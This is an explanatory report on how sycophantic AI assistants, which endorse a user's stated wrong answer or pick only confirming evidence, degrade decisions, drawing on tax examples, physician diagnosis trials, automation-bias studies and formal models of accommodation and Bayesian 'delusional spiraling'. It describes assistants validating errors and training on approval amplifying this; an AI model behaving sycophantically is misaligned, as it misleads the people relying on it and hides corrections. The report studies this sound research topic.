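# Sycophantic AI advice and decision quality when users start out wrong

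## How advice corrects a mistaken first judgment and how agreement prevents it

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to shift its answers or choice of arguments toward the view the user has expressed. People take tax questions, symptoms, investments and work problems to these assistants, mostly chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, and often have already formed an opinion. An assistant that agrees does little damage if the opinion is right, but if the opinion is wrong, it withholds the correction that made its advice worth asking for.

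Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked participants in a large experiment to estimate a worker's tax bill and offered a bonus for any estimate within $500 of the correct answer. The worker earns $50,000. Federal tax is 10% on the first $20,000 and 20% on income from there up to $60,000, and state tax is a flat 5% of all income. The total is $2,000 plus $6,000 plus $2,500, or $10,500. An easy mistake is to apply the 20% rate to the whole income, which gives a total of $12,500. Suppose the worker makes this mistake, then tells an assistant the figure and asks whether it sounds right.

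The $12,500 is the worker's initial judgment, the answer held before seeing any advice. The assistant's reply is the advice, and what the worker then writes down is the final decision. If the assistant works through the brackets and arrives at $10,500, the worker has a $2,000 gap to explain and may well find the mistake, though people also sometimes insist on their original number. If the assistant replies that $12,500 looks about right, the worker has no gap to explain and will probably write down $12,500.

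### Eight ways it can go

Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) counted all eight in a reply to comments on their melanoma study. In that study, 109 physicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's diagnosis and explanation.

| Initial judgment | Advice | Final decision | What happened | Cases |
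|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Physician keeps a diagnosis the AI shares | 795 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Physician drops a right diagnosis the AI shares | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Physician resists bad advice | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Bad advice spoils a right diagnosis | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Advice repairs the error | 199 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Physician rejects the correction | 160 |
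| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Physician drops an error the AI shares | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error survives | 131 |

The physicians' first diagnosis was wrong 509 times. They corrected 55% of these errors when the AI disagreed with the diagnosis (199 of 359) and 13% when it agreed (19 of 150).

The advice contributed little even to those 19 corrections. When advice matches the initial judgment, following it and ignoring it lead to the same final decision, so the advised answer cannot move anyone from wrong to right. The physicians changed these diagnoses for some other reason, perhaps because they doubted the AI's explanation or just looked at the lesion again a few weeks later. They also abandoned 58 correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with, about 7% of such cases, so the counts throughout the table include some random changes.

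When the answer is a number, even wrong advice can help a user correct a mistake. An assistant that forgets the state tax would wrongly answer $8,000, but the $4,500 gap between that and the worker's own wrong answer may still lead the worker to recheck the brackets. So advice has to differ from a mistaken judgment to correct it, and it has to be right for simply following it to be enough. Wrong advice can't help this way in a choice between melanoma and mole, because there is only one wrong answer, so the advice would match the user's mistake.

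The corrective value of advice is the accuracy gained when it turns wrong initial judgments into right final decisions. Here, advice corrected 199 of 1,508 diagnoses, a gain of about 13 percentage points before subtracting the 64 diagnoses that bad advice changed from right to wrong. Counting every kind of switch, accuracy rose from 66% to 73%.

### Agreement by coincidence and agreement by adaptation

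A false confirmation occurs when wrong advice agrees with a wrong initial judgment. The term comes from *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), a thesis on how physicians work with diagnostic AI. Rosenbacke had eleven physicians think aloud while diagnosing recurrent ear infections in children, first alone and then with AI. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, they tended to stop looking for more information.

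That makes the error hard to catch, and some proposals for using AI would miss it entirely. *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) responds to one of them, in which Kempt and Nagel argued that an AI could serve as a physician's second opinion unless its conclusion diverges significantly from the physician's own. Under such a rule, nobody checks further once the AI and the physician agree, so every false confirmation counts as a success.

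Nothing in the definition says why the advice was wrong. The melanoma AI judged the lesion and never saw the physician's diagnosis, so it had nothing to defer to. It still erred on 29% of the lesions that physicians had got wrong, against 15% of those they had got right, presumably because some lesions are hard for everybody. False confirmation would exist if no assistant had ever flattered anyone. (Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking, is another separate problem, and it needs no initial judgment at all.)

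Sycophantic confirmation is false confirmation that occurs because the assistant adapted to the user's stated view. Asking the question again without that view tests for it. If the assistant computes $10,500 when the worker gives no figure but endorses $12,500 when the worker proposes it, the agreement was sycophantic. If it answers $12,500 both times, the problem is its competence with tax brackets. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same distinction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They count endorsements of a false belief that the user's message conveys, and exclude failures of competence that would arise without any such signal. The belief can be implicit, as when someone asks why the experts lie about climate change.

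In a live conversation, the two kinds of agreement are harder to distinguish. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items for imaginary survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submit a final version to be scored against experts' rankings. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice. The larger the share of a person's wrong picks that reappeared in the advice, the worse their final ranking. The paper doesn't report how GPT-4o ranked the items alone, so GPT-4o might have made some of the shared errors anyway. Koyuturk and colleagues also suggest that part of the copying occurs because items already in the conversation become more likely to reappear, not because the model is trying to please the user. This report defines sycophancy by behavior, so such copying still counts if the user's view changed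 the answer.

An assistant can also be sycophantic while saying only true things, by choosing which ones to mention. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) classifies a model's response as sycophantic agreement if it passes over a better idea and so leaves the user's own in place. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives an example in which a person must guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 and proposes "increases by 2". The actual rule is that all three numbers are even. If an assistant offers 8-10-12, the example fits the actual rule, but the person grows more confident in the wrong one. In the tax case, the assistant might remark that an income of $50,000 does reach the 20% bracket, which is true but doesn't correct the mistake.

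Part of the cause is training on human approval. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model to their choices, and train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Shapira and colleagues proved that if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones, even light training on that reward makes the assistant agree with false beliefs more often. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, and Bo and colleagues recount that the company blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

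Sycophancy moves cases between rows of the table by replacing disagreement with agreement. This makes a wrong diagnosis less likely to be corrected when the AI would otherwise have given right advice, but it also protects a right diagnosis when the AI would otherwise have given wrong advice. A rough calculation from the melanoma counts shows the size of both effects. If the AI had seen each physician's diagnosis and deferred to it in one disagreement out of four, and physicians had reacted to agreement and disagreement as they did in the study, they would have lost about 38 corrections and kept about 14 right diagnoses that they otherwise lost. The net gain would have fallen from 96 right diagnoses to a little over 70. The losses are larger because the AI was right in 359 of the disagreements and the physicians in only 146. The gains could exceed the losses where the user is usually the better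 judge.

### Three comparisons that sound alike

"Sycophantic advice makes decisions worse" can mean at least three things, depending on what the decisions are worse than.

Bo and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a candid one by having 24 novices debug machine-learning models, once with a chatbot that validated their misconceptions and once with one that corrected them. The novices did significantly worse with the validating chatbot. Batista and Griffiths likewise compared several kinds of AI feedback. Such experiments isolate the harm from sycophancy, but they don't show whether the same people would have done better without a chatbot.

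Testing whether sycophantic advice is better than no advice requires a control group that makes the same decisions without an assistant. The result can easily point in the opposite direction from a comparison with a candid assistant. In an invented example, 100 workers have all written down $12,500 when the right figure is $10,500. Given a chance to revise without an assistant, 10 of them spot the error. A candid assistant tells all 100 the right figure, and 60 accept it. A sycophantic assistant agrees with the wrong answer half the time, so 50 workers hear the right figure and 30 of them accept it, while only 2 of the other 50 find the mistake. The sycophantic assistant therefore leads to 32 right answers, far fewer than the 60 with the candid assistant but more than three times the 10 without an assistant.

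Workers who do worse with a sycophantic assistant than with a candid one may therefore do either better or worse than they would with no AI. If the assistant gives way 95 times in 100, it supplies perhaps 3 corrections, and most of the other workers don't check their answers again because it has reassured them. Total corrections could then fall below 10, leaving the workers worse off than they would have been alone. A real assistant's effect depends on how often it gives way, how often it is right when it doesn't, and how much checking its agreement prevents.

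Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they were leaning, then had them make a final choice either straight away or after chatting with an AI. Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving far more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. On problems with a correct answer, people who had chatted with it still made modestly smaller errors than people who had used no AI, by about 0.12 standard deviations.

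The remaining comparison is between a person's initial judgment and their final decision. The melanoma table and Rosenbacke's ear-infection study both use it. It shows which errors were corrected, and it needs no separate baseline group because everyone serves as their own baseline. However, people also revise their answers without advice, so not all of the change can be attributed to the assistant. A more serious problem for studying sycophancy is that the comparison misses errors people would have corrected if the assistant hadn't agreed with them. Suppose the worker would have rechecked the brackets that evening but didn't because the assistant said the figure was fine. The figure is $12,500 both before and after the advice, so the assistant appears to have had no effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when the first decision already matches the advice, nobody can infer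 from the outcome whether the person relied on the advice. Detecting this kind of harm requires a group that gets the same chance to revise without an assistant.

### Why the problem needs a right answer

All of this assumes that the answers can be checked, as a tax total or a melanoma diagnosis can. Conlon and Schwardmann class seven of thirty tasks as objective. In one, Ann reports an average guess of 30 pounds from 25 people, Bob reports an average of 70 pounds from another 75, and the true weight is defined as the average of all 100 guesses, so the answer is 60 pounds. Another asks for a forecast of a company's earnings when the rule that generates them is known.

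Not every problem about money can be scored. The same experiment asked people to split $1,000 between a savings account at 2% and a riskier stock fund, and the best split depends on how much a loss would bother them. Some forecasts are also hard to score. The value of an S&P 500 investment in three years will eventually be known, but a sensible forecast can miss it through bad luck.

Decisions that depend on taste have no right answer to score against. If someone leans toward paying little for two bags of coffee and an assistant encourages them, there is no measurable error. For such decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann measure whether people who leaned in opposite directions end up closer together (convergence) or further apart (divergence). This is a reasonable test of whether agreement drives people to extremes, but it cannot show that anyone decided better. In a task with a right answer,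 a person who leaned the right way and then moved toward the middle has got worse.

Their design has a related limit even on the tax problem, because participants started by giving a leaning toward "a smaller share of earnings" or "a larger share" rather than a figure. The experiment can compare final errors with and without a chat, but it cannot cleanly separate people who began right from those who began wrong, which the melanoma table does.

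Interpersonal conflicts are an intermediate case. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered conflicts in which a crowd of outside readers had judged one party to be in the wrong. Among those who took that party's role, the ones who got sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right than the ones who got candid replies. The crowd's verdict may well be correct, but it is a consensus of opinion, so a participant who disagrees with it has not made the same kind of mistake as the worker with the $12,500 tax bill.

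## Automation bias and sycophantic confirmation as two different failures

A worker who starts out right can also end up with the wrong tax bill. Suppose the worker correctly calculates $10,500 from the brackets, then asks an assistant to work out the total as well. The assistant leaves out the state tax and answers $8,000. The worker assumes the software is more likely to be right and writes down $8,000. This is automation bias, because the worker accepted a machine's output in place of their own checking, and the assistant did not flatter them. Automation bias also includes assuming that nothing is wrong because a machine gave no warning.

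The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when flight computers were taking over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection to reduce human error. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier wanted to know whether the computers also led to new errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, defines two kinds. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without verifying it or despite contradictory evidence. Writing down $8,000 is a commission error. If the worker had left the state tax off a draft return, asked the assistant to check it, and filed it because the assistant raised no objection, that would be an omission error.

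Skitka tested automation bias on 80 students in a flight simulator. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always right. Even so, they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They put the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was really 94%, so excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors.

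The aid helped overall, though. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 out of 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. So an aid can add a new kind of error and still be worth having. The result for Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot was roughly similar.

### One worker, two failures

Like the worker in the previous section, whose mistaken $12,500 the assistant endorsed, the $8,000 worker hands in a wrong figure after talking to an assistant. The two cases have little else in common.

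The $8,000 error began in the software, so the assistant would have given anyone the same answer. In the $12,500 case, the assistant's advice was wrong only because of the mistake in what the worker typed.

The $8,000 worker would have filed the right figure without the assistant. The assistant caused the error, and a before-and-after comparison shows it easily because the worker's figure was correct before the advice and wrong afterward. The $12,500 worker was already wrong and lost only the chance of a correction, which the same comparison misses.

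The remedies differ for the same reason. The $8,000 worker should trust their own sum more, or at least ask why the two figures disagree. That advice doesn't help the $12,500 worker, whose own sum is wrong and who has no disagreement to look into. They need to ask the question again without mentioning their figure.

### Changing only the user's stated view

Asking again without the worker's figure, as in the previous section, is the simplest test for sycophancy. The full version holds the case fixed, changes only the view that the user states, and looks for changes in the advice. For the tax question this means asking three times in separate conversations, once with no figure, once with the right figure and once with the wrong one. Four imaginary assistants might answer like this:

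| Assistant | No figure stated | Worker says $10,500 | Worker says $12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the state tax | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Misreads the brackets as the worker did | $12,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Competent but sycophantic | $10,500 | $10,500 | $12,500 |
| Forgets the state tax and is sycophantic | $8,000 | $10,500 | $12,500 |

Three of the four assistants confirm the $12,500 mistake, but only a sycophantic assistant's answer changes with the worker's. In the bottom row, sycophancy also stops the assistant from giving its own wrong answer to a worker who is right.

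Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so the test has to compare how often each answer appears over many runs. The prompts also have to be identical except for the user's stated view, because other differences in wording might change the answer.

The same logic can show which features of a user's message matter. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) told models that a physician disagreed with their diagnosis and favored another answer, and varied who the physician was. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted most when the wrong answer came from a specialist in the field. But a specialist's opinion is evidence about a patient, and an adviser who ignored it completely would be making a different mistake. The test shows that the advice depends on the stated view, but not whether it depends on that view too much. Excessive dependence is easy to identify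 in tax arithmetic, where the worker's guess has no bearing on the brackets, and harder to judge for the diagnosis of a rash.

### The trial with 44 physicians

In most experiments on automation bias with chatbots, researchers decide in advance which of the chatbot's answers will be wrong, so they know when a person should reject the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this kind, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the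 other half to a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The cases with errors were randomly ordered among the others, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's summary.

Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

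These are averages over all six cases, and both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the three with planted errors was about 28 points, and presumably larger among physicians who read the bad advice. That is a large loss for people who had just taken a course on evaluating AI output.

The trial isolates automation bias because every physician in the affected group had access to the same wrong recommendations, regardless of what they thought about the patient. Since the advice could not adapt to them, the trial does not measure the effect of sycophantic agreement. Some physicians may have suspected the planted wrong diagnosis before they opened the recommendation, which would then have confirmed their error by coincidence. The trial compares final scores between groups, so it cannot distinguish these physicians from colleagues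 who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the advice.

The comparison group received good advice rather than no AI advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from erroneous advice with the loss of good advice. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone, but would have made it with GPT-4o's correct help, adds to the gap even if the bad advice didn't change their diagnosis.

Experiments with an unassisted group avoid this problem. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations on samples with 60% dark cells. People with the AI got about a third of those samples wrong (32% if the researchers had warned them about errors, 35% if not). People without it got only 4% wrong, so most of the AI group's errors came from the advice.

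### What happened to people who began right and people who began wrong

To tell who started out right and who started out wrong, an experiment has to record people's judgments before they receive advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did this in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They showed 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and asked whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets answered, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

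Wrong advice could lead people who began right to change their answer. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Those rounds seem to include some in which the person had already made the same mistake and so couldn't switch, which means the rate among people who began right is probably somewhat higher. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, close to guessing on a two-way choice, while the cadets scored 77%. People who are guessing have some reason to defer to the AI, but the gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

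The results are much less clear for people who began wrong. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice repeated their own mistake, and the paper doesn't analyze these cases separately. For people who began wrong and got correct advice, it reports "algorithm aversion" (rejecting correct advice) at about 45% in both groups, but this can't be the share who refused a correction. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected it in nine out of ten of the rounds where they got it. The count almost certainly includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

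Studies without planted errors provide some of this evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and sources. They corrected 110 of the 215 decisions they initially got wrong (about half) and switched to a wrong answer in 23 of the 521 they initially got right (about 4%). Because the AI's errors occurred naturally, these counts don't show how many of the 105 remaining mistakes it had endorsed and how many it had contradicted. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians also answered first, and when the model then gave a biased response, their second answers frequently stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce this. The confidence interval for that result's odds ratio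 runs from 6 to over 5,800, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives almost no information about its size.

People seem to notice that AI advice has influenced them, but not whether it made their answers better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change.

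How much wrong advice people accept also depends on how much effort it takes to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people doing AI-assisted annotation corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they already thought well of AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, time pressure made errors from following wrong advice larger but no more frequent. The choice to consult an AI may largely determine whether people follow it. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* describes a puzzle experiment with an optional chatbot that gave planted wrong answers to some questions. Participants who opened it followed its correct answers over 90% of the time and its wrong ones about 80% of the time.

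### Why the remedies can conflict

If people adopt AI advice too readily, an obvious fix is to have them decide before they see it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* offers good recent support, describing a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. People who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment deferred to it more, even the physicians, who otherwise resisted its mistakes well.

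Working out an answer before seeing advice helps protect people from a mistaken assistant, but sharing that answer can lead a sycophantic assistant to confirm their error. In the experiments above, participants gave their committed answers to the experimenters, and the advice stayed the same regardless. In a chat window, somebody who has just worked out $12,500 is quite likely to type "I get $12,500, is that right?", which gives a sycophantic assistant an answer to agree with. A worker who had simply asked for the total, without calculating it first, would have got $10,500 from the same assistant.

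A worker who skips the sum isn't protected either, because they will accept $8,000 from an assistant that forgets the state tax. In principle, writing down an answer first and keeping it out of the prompt should guard against both failures. Keeping it out is harder when the judgment is mixed up with the facts. For example, a physician who writes "rule out pneumonia" describes the task and also discloses a suspicion. The order of work matters for clinical software too, and Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

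Accuracy labels have a similar weakness. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six vignettes with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations available, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light. The researchers derived these case-level signals from three other language models. The physicians who saw the labels scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

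This is a sensible defense against planted errors, but much of it could fail against sycophancy. Benchmarks usually pose questions without including a user's opinion, so a model can score very well and still agree with a physician who states a wrong diagnosis. The high score would make that agreement more convincing. The traffic light could still work if the three other models assess the patient without seeing the physician's opinion. If they read the same conversation, they may all agree with the wrong diagnosis.

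Making an assistant less agreeable also exposes users to more disagreement, some of which will be wrong. This is an improvement for users who check, but those with strong automation bias will give up right answers that a more sycophantic assistant would not have challenged.

### When both failures occur together

The two failures can happen at once, because sycophancy is a property of the assistant's advice and automation bias is a property of the person's response to it. If the $12,500 worker read "looks about right" and went through the brackets again anyway, the advice was sycophantic but did no harm. If the worker took the reply as an independent check and stopped there, both failures occurred, and removing either one might have prevented the error on the return.

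The two failures can also combine when the assistant says nothing about an error. Suppose the worker pastes in a draft letter to the tax office that mentions $12,500 and asks for comments. A sycophantic assistant might tidy the wording but leave the figure alone because the worker sounds sure of it. The worker reasonably assumes that the assistant would have mentioned a $2,000 mistake. This is an omission error caused by sycophancy, and a test that counts only explicit endorsements would miss it.

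An error can also pass from the machine to the user and back. On Monday, the worker accepts a figure of $8,000 from one assistant. On Tuesday, they start a new conversation and say their tax comes to $8,000, and a sycophantic assistant agrees. The worker now remembers the figure as their own and seems to have two sources for it, though it came from a single mistake, a tax the first assistant left out.

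Agreement makes people harder to correct afterwards. Earlier work reviewed in *What's the Difference?* (2026) found that advice raised people's certainty more when it matched their initial judgment than when it contradicted it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) observed 23 expert quiz players working with AI agents over 24 matches. Overall, the players missed correct AI suggestions (under-reliance) in only 3.7% of opportunities, but under-reliance was 60.7% when an AI suggestion agreed with a player's own wrong first answer.

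Sycophantic confirmation may be riskiest when it comes from a generally reliable assistant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If an assistant gets neutral questions right nearly every time, its users reasonably learn to stop checking its answers. They then also accept its answers unchecked when they have already told it what they think.

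## Formal models of an adviser who agrees too often

A small model shows how much agreement users can receive from an assistant before they would do better without it. The user faces a question with two possible answers, such as melanoma or harmless mole, and their initial judgment is right with probability *p*. If the user stated no view, the assistant's answer would be right with probability *a*, independently of whether the user is right. When the two answers differ, the assistant endorses the user's with probability *s*, its accommodation rate. When it disagrees openly, the user switches to its answer with probability *r*.

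Only voiced disagreements can change a decision. The user is wrong and the assistant right in (1 − *p*)*a* of cases, and the reverse holds in *p*(1 − *a*) of cases. The user hears a share (1 − *s*) of both kinds and gives in to a share *r* of those, so the gain is (1 − *s*)*r* times the difference between the two. The difference simplifies to *a* − *p*, which gives:

final accuracy = *p* + (1 − *s*) *r* (*a* − *p*)

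Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.60, *a* is 0.85 and *r* is 0.70. Of 1,000 users, 400 begin wrong. An assistant that never accommodates corrects 238 of them and misleads 63 who began right, so user accuracy rises from 60% to 77.5%. If the assistant accommodates in 80% of disagreements, it corrects about 48 users and misleads about 13, and user accuracy rises only to 63.5%.

Agreement alone therefore removes the gain but can't push accuracy below the starting 60%, as long as the assistant is the better judge and gives way equally often to users who are right and users who are wrong. If it never gave way to users who were right but gave way to more than about 74% of those who were wrong, perhaps because mistaken users argued harder, accuracy would fall below 60%.

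### When agreement ends checking

Now suppose that people without an assistant would recheck their answers and fix 20% of their errors, raising their accuracy from 60% to 68%, and that people with an assistant don't recheck. Users of a candid assistant still do much better than people without one, at 77.5%. But an assistant that accommodates 80% of the time leaves its users 4.5 points less accurate than they would be with no AI.

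The break-even accommodation rate is about 0.54, where 0.60 + 0.175(1 − *s*) equals 0.68. The rate is higher among users who began wrong because they have no right answer for bad advice to change. They would correct 20% of their errors alone and (1 − *s*) × 0.70 × 0.85 of them with the assistant, so they break even when *s* is about 0.66.

Between those two rates, whether the assistant helps depends on which users are counted. At *s* = 0.6, the assistant corrects 95 of the 1,000 users, more than the 80 who would have corrected themselves. It also misleads 25 users who began right, so the net gain is 70 and the group does worse than it would alone. Researchers who studied only people who began wrong would conclude that the assistant helps.

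The break-even rates move a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Break-even *s*, all users | Break-even *s*, users who began wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| People alone repair 10% of their errors instead of 20% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Users switch after 50% of disagreements instead of 70% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| The assistant's own answers are right 75% of the time | 0.24 | 0.62 |
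| The assistant is right 85% of the time overall, but only 75% where the user is wrong | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Half of the rechecking survives the assistant's agreement | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The overall figure is the same whether or not the assistant's and user's errors are independent. The share of cases where only the assistant is right, minus the share where only the user is right, always equals *a* − *p*. But the more their errors overlap, the fewer corrections the assistant can offer users who began wrong.

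A single switching rate is also a simplification. In the melanoma study, physicians switched in 55% of disagreements when their first answer was wrong and 44% when it was right. Putting those rates into the example lowers the overall break-even to about 0.46.

The most important assumption is that users stop rechecking once the AI agrees with them. If they kept checking as they would alone, no accommodation rate in this example could leave them worse off than without AI.

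Users may plausibly stop checking because it takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who earns a reward γ for a right answer, pays a penalty β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ if they work the problem out themselves. Given that effort, this person reasonably accepts the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least their own chance minus λ/(γ + β). With a reward of $20, a penalty of $10 and effort worth $3, they accept an answer up to 10 percentage points less reliable than their own work would be.

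Agreement also looks like stronger evidence than it is. In the worked example, a user who thinks the assistant never accommodates should become 89% sure of an answer it endorses, up from 60%. If the assistant actually accommodates 80% of the time, the answers it endorses are right only 64% of the time. A user who is 89% sure has much less reason to recheck the sum than one who is 64% sure.

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a decision-maker without this overconfidence, who knows exactly how reliable the advice is, chooses how much more information to buy, and then acts. They judge the quality of the final decision without subtracting the cost of checking. For questions with two possible states of the world, they prove that advice never lowers average decision quality, whatever the payoffs and for a broad class of checking costs.

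That is compatible with the worked example, where two-option users drop from 68% to 63.5%. Users who knew that the assistant gave way 80% of the time would treat its agreement as nearly worthless and keep checking when checking was worthwhile. The loss relative to no AI on a two-option question therefore comes from people trusting agreement more than they should, or otherwise checking too little.

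With three possible states, even well-informed people can make worse decisions with AI advice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a clinician must decide whether to treat a patient who is mildly ill (30% likely), is severely ill (10%) or has a condition that makes treatment harmful (60%). Treatment is worth 1, 3 and −3 respectively, and no treatment is worth 0. Without AI, the clinician finds it worthwhile to order tests and then makes decisions worth 0.364 on average. Now suppose an AI always reports truthfully whether the patient is severely ill. If the patient is, the clinician treats. If not, the odds are two to one that treatment would do harm, so the clinician neither orders tests nor treats. The decisions are then worth 0.300 on average, about 17.6% less.

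The clinician is still better off overall, because skipping the tests saves 0.244. Mildly ill patients are worse off, because testing would have found some of them and treatment would have helped them. The AI tells the clinician enough that further testing no longer seems worth its cost, so this harm occurs even though the AI neither flatters anyone nor makes mistakes.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

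In the two-option model, advice is a single yes or no, but in a conversation the assistant can give examples and arguments over many turns. Batista and Griffiths ask what happens to a Bayesian user, who correctly weighs each new piece of evidence against their prior beliefs, when the assistant picks evidence to fit the user's hypothesis.

In one model, the user sees some initial data and names a hypothesis, choosing among the candidates in proportion to how likely each seems. An unbiased assistant ignores the hypothesis and draws its next example from the real world. With enough such examples, the user settles on whichever candidate best matches the truth. A sycophantic assistant draws its example as if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as though the example were independent evidence.

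In a hypothetical case, a user thinks explanation A is 60% likely and B 40%. Each piece of evidence favors A 70% of the time if A is true and 30% of the time if B is true. The user names A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the assistant draws evidence as if the named explanation were true. Evidence for A raises the user's belief in A to 78%, and evidence for B lowers it to 39%. The average of these beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is exactly 60%, the same as before the evidence.

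Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses. The calculation doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true, so the average belief can't move toward the truth. If B were true and the evidence came from the world, one piece of evidence would lower the average belief in A to 51%.

Individual users' beliefs do change, though. On average, those who name A end up 66% sure of it, and those who name B go from 40% to 49% sure of B. If the conversation continues long enough, about 60% of users become practically certain of A and the other 40% become practically certain of B, whichever is true.

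This result resembles the accuracy formula in that sycophancy prevents the user from learning but doesn't make the average belief worse than it was at the start. Sycophancy also makes the user more confident, and confident people check less, so the argument supports the assumption that turned a lost gain into a net loss. The argument doesn't require wishful thinking, only that the user doesn't know how the assistant chose its examples. Batista and Griffiths then tested the prediction in a rule-discovery experiment.

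### Ideal reasoners who become certain of something false

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated whether it helps users to know that a chatbot agrees too often. They were motivated by cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas over long chatbot conversations, but their model applies to any factual question with two answers.

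The simulated user begins undecided between a true and a false answer. In each round, the user voices one of the two answers, choosing each with probability equal to their current belief in it. The bot privately sees two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. With probability π, it replies sycophantically, making whatever claim would most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random. The user then updates their belief before the next round.

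Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. A user who believes the bot is impartial reaches that level of certainty once misleading messages outnumber accurate ones by twelve. Users almost never reached it with an impartial bot. They reached it significantly more often at π = 0.1, and in half of all conversations at π = 1, when the bot's replies depended only on what the user said.

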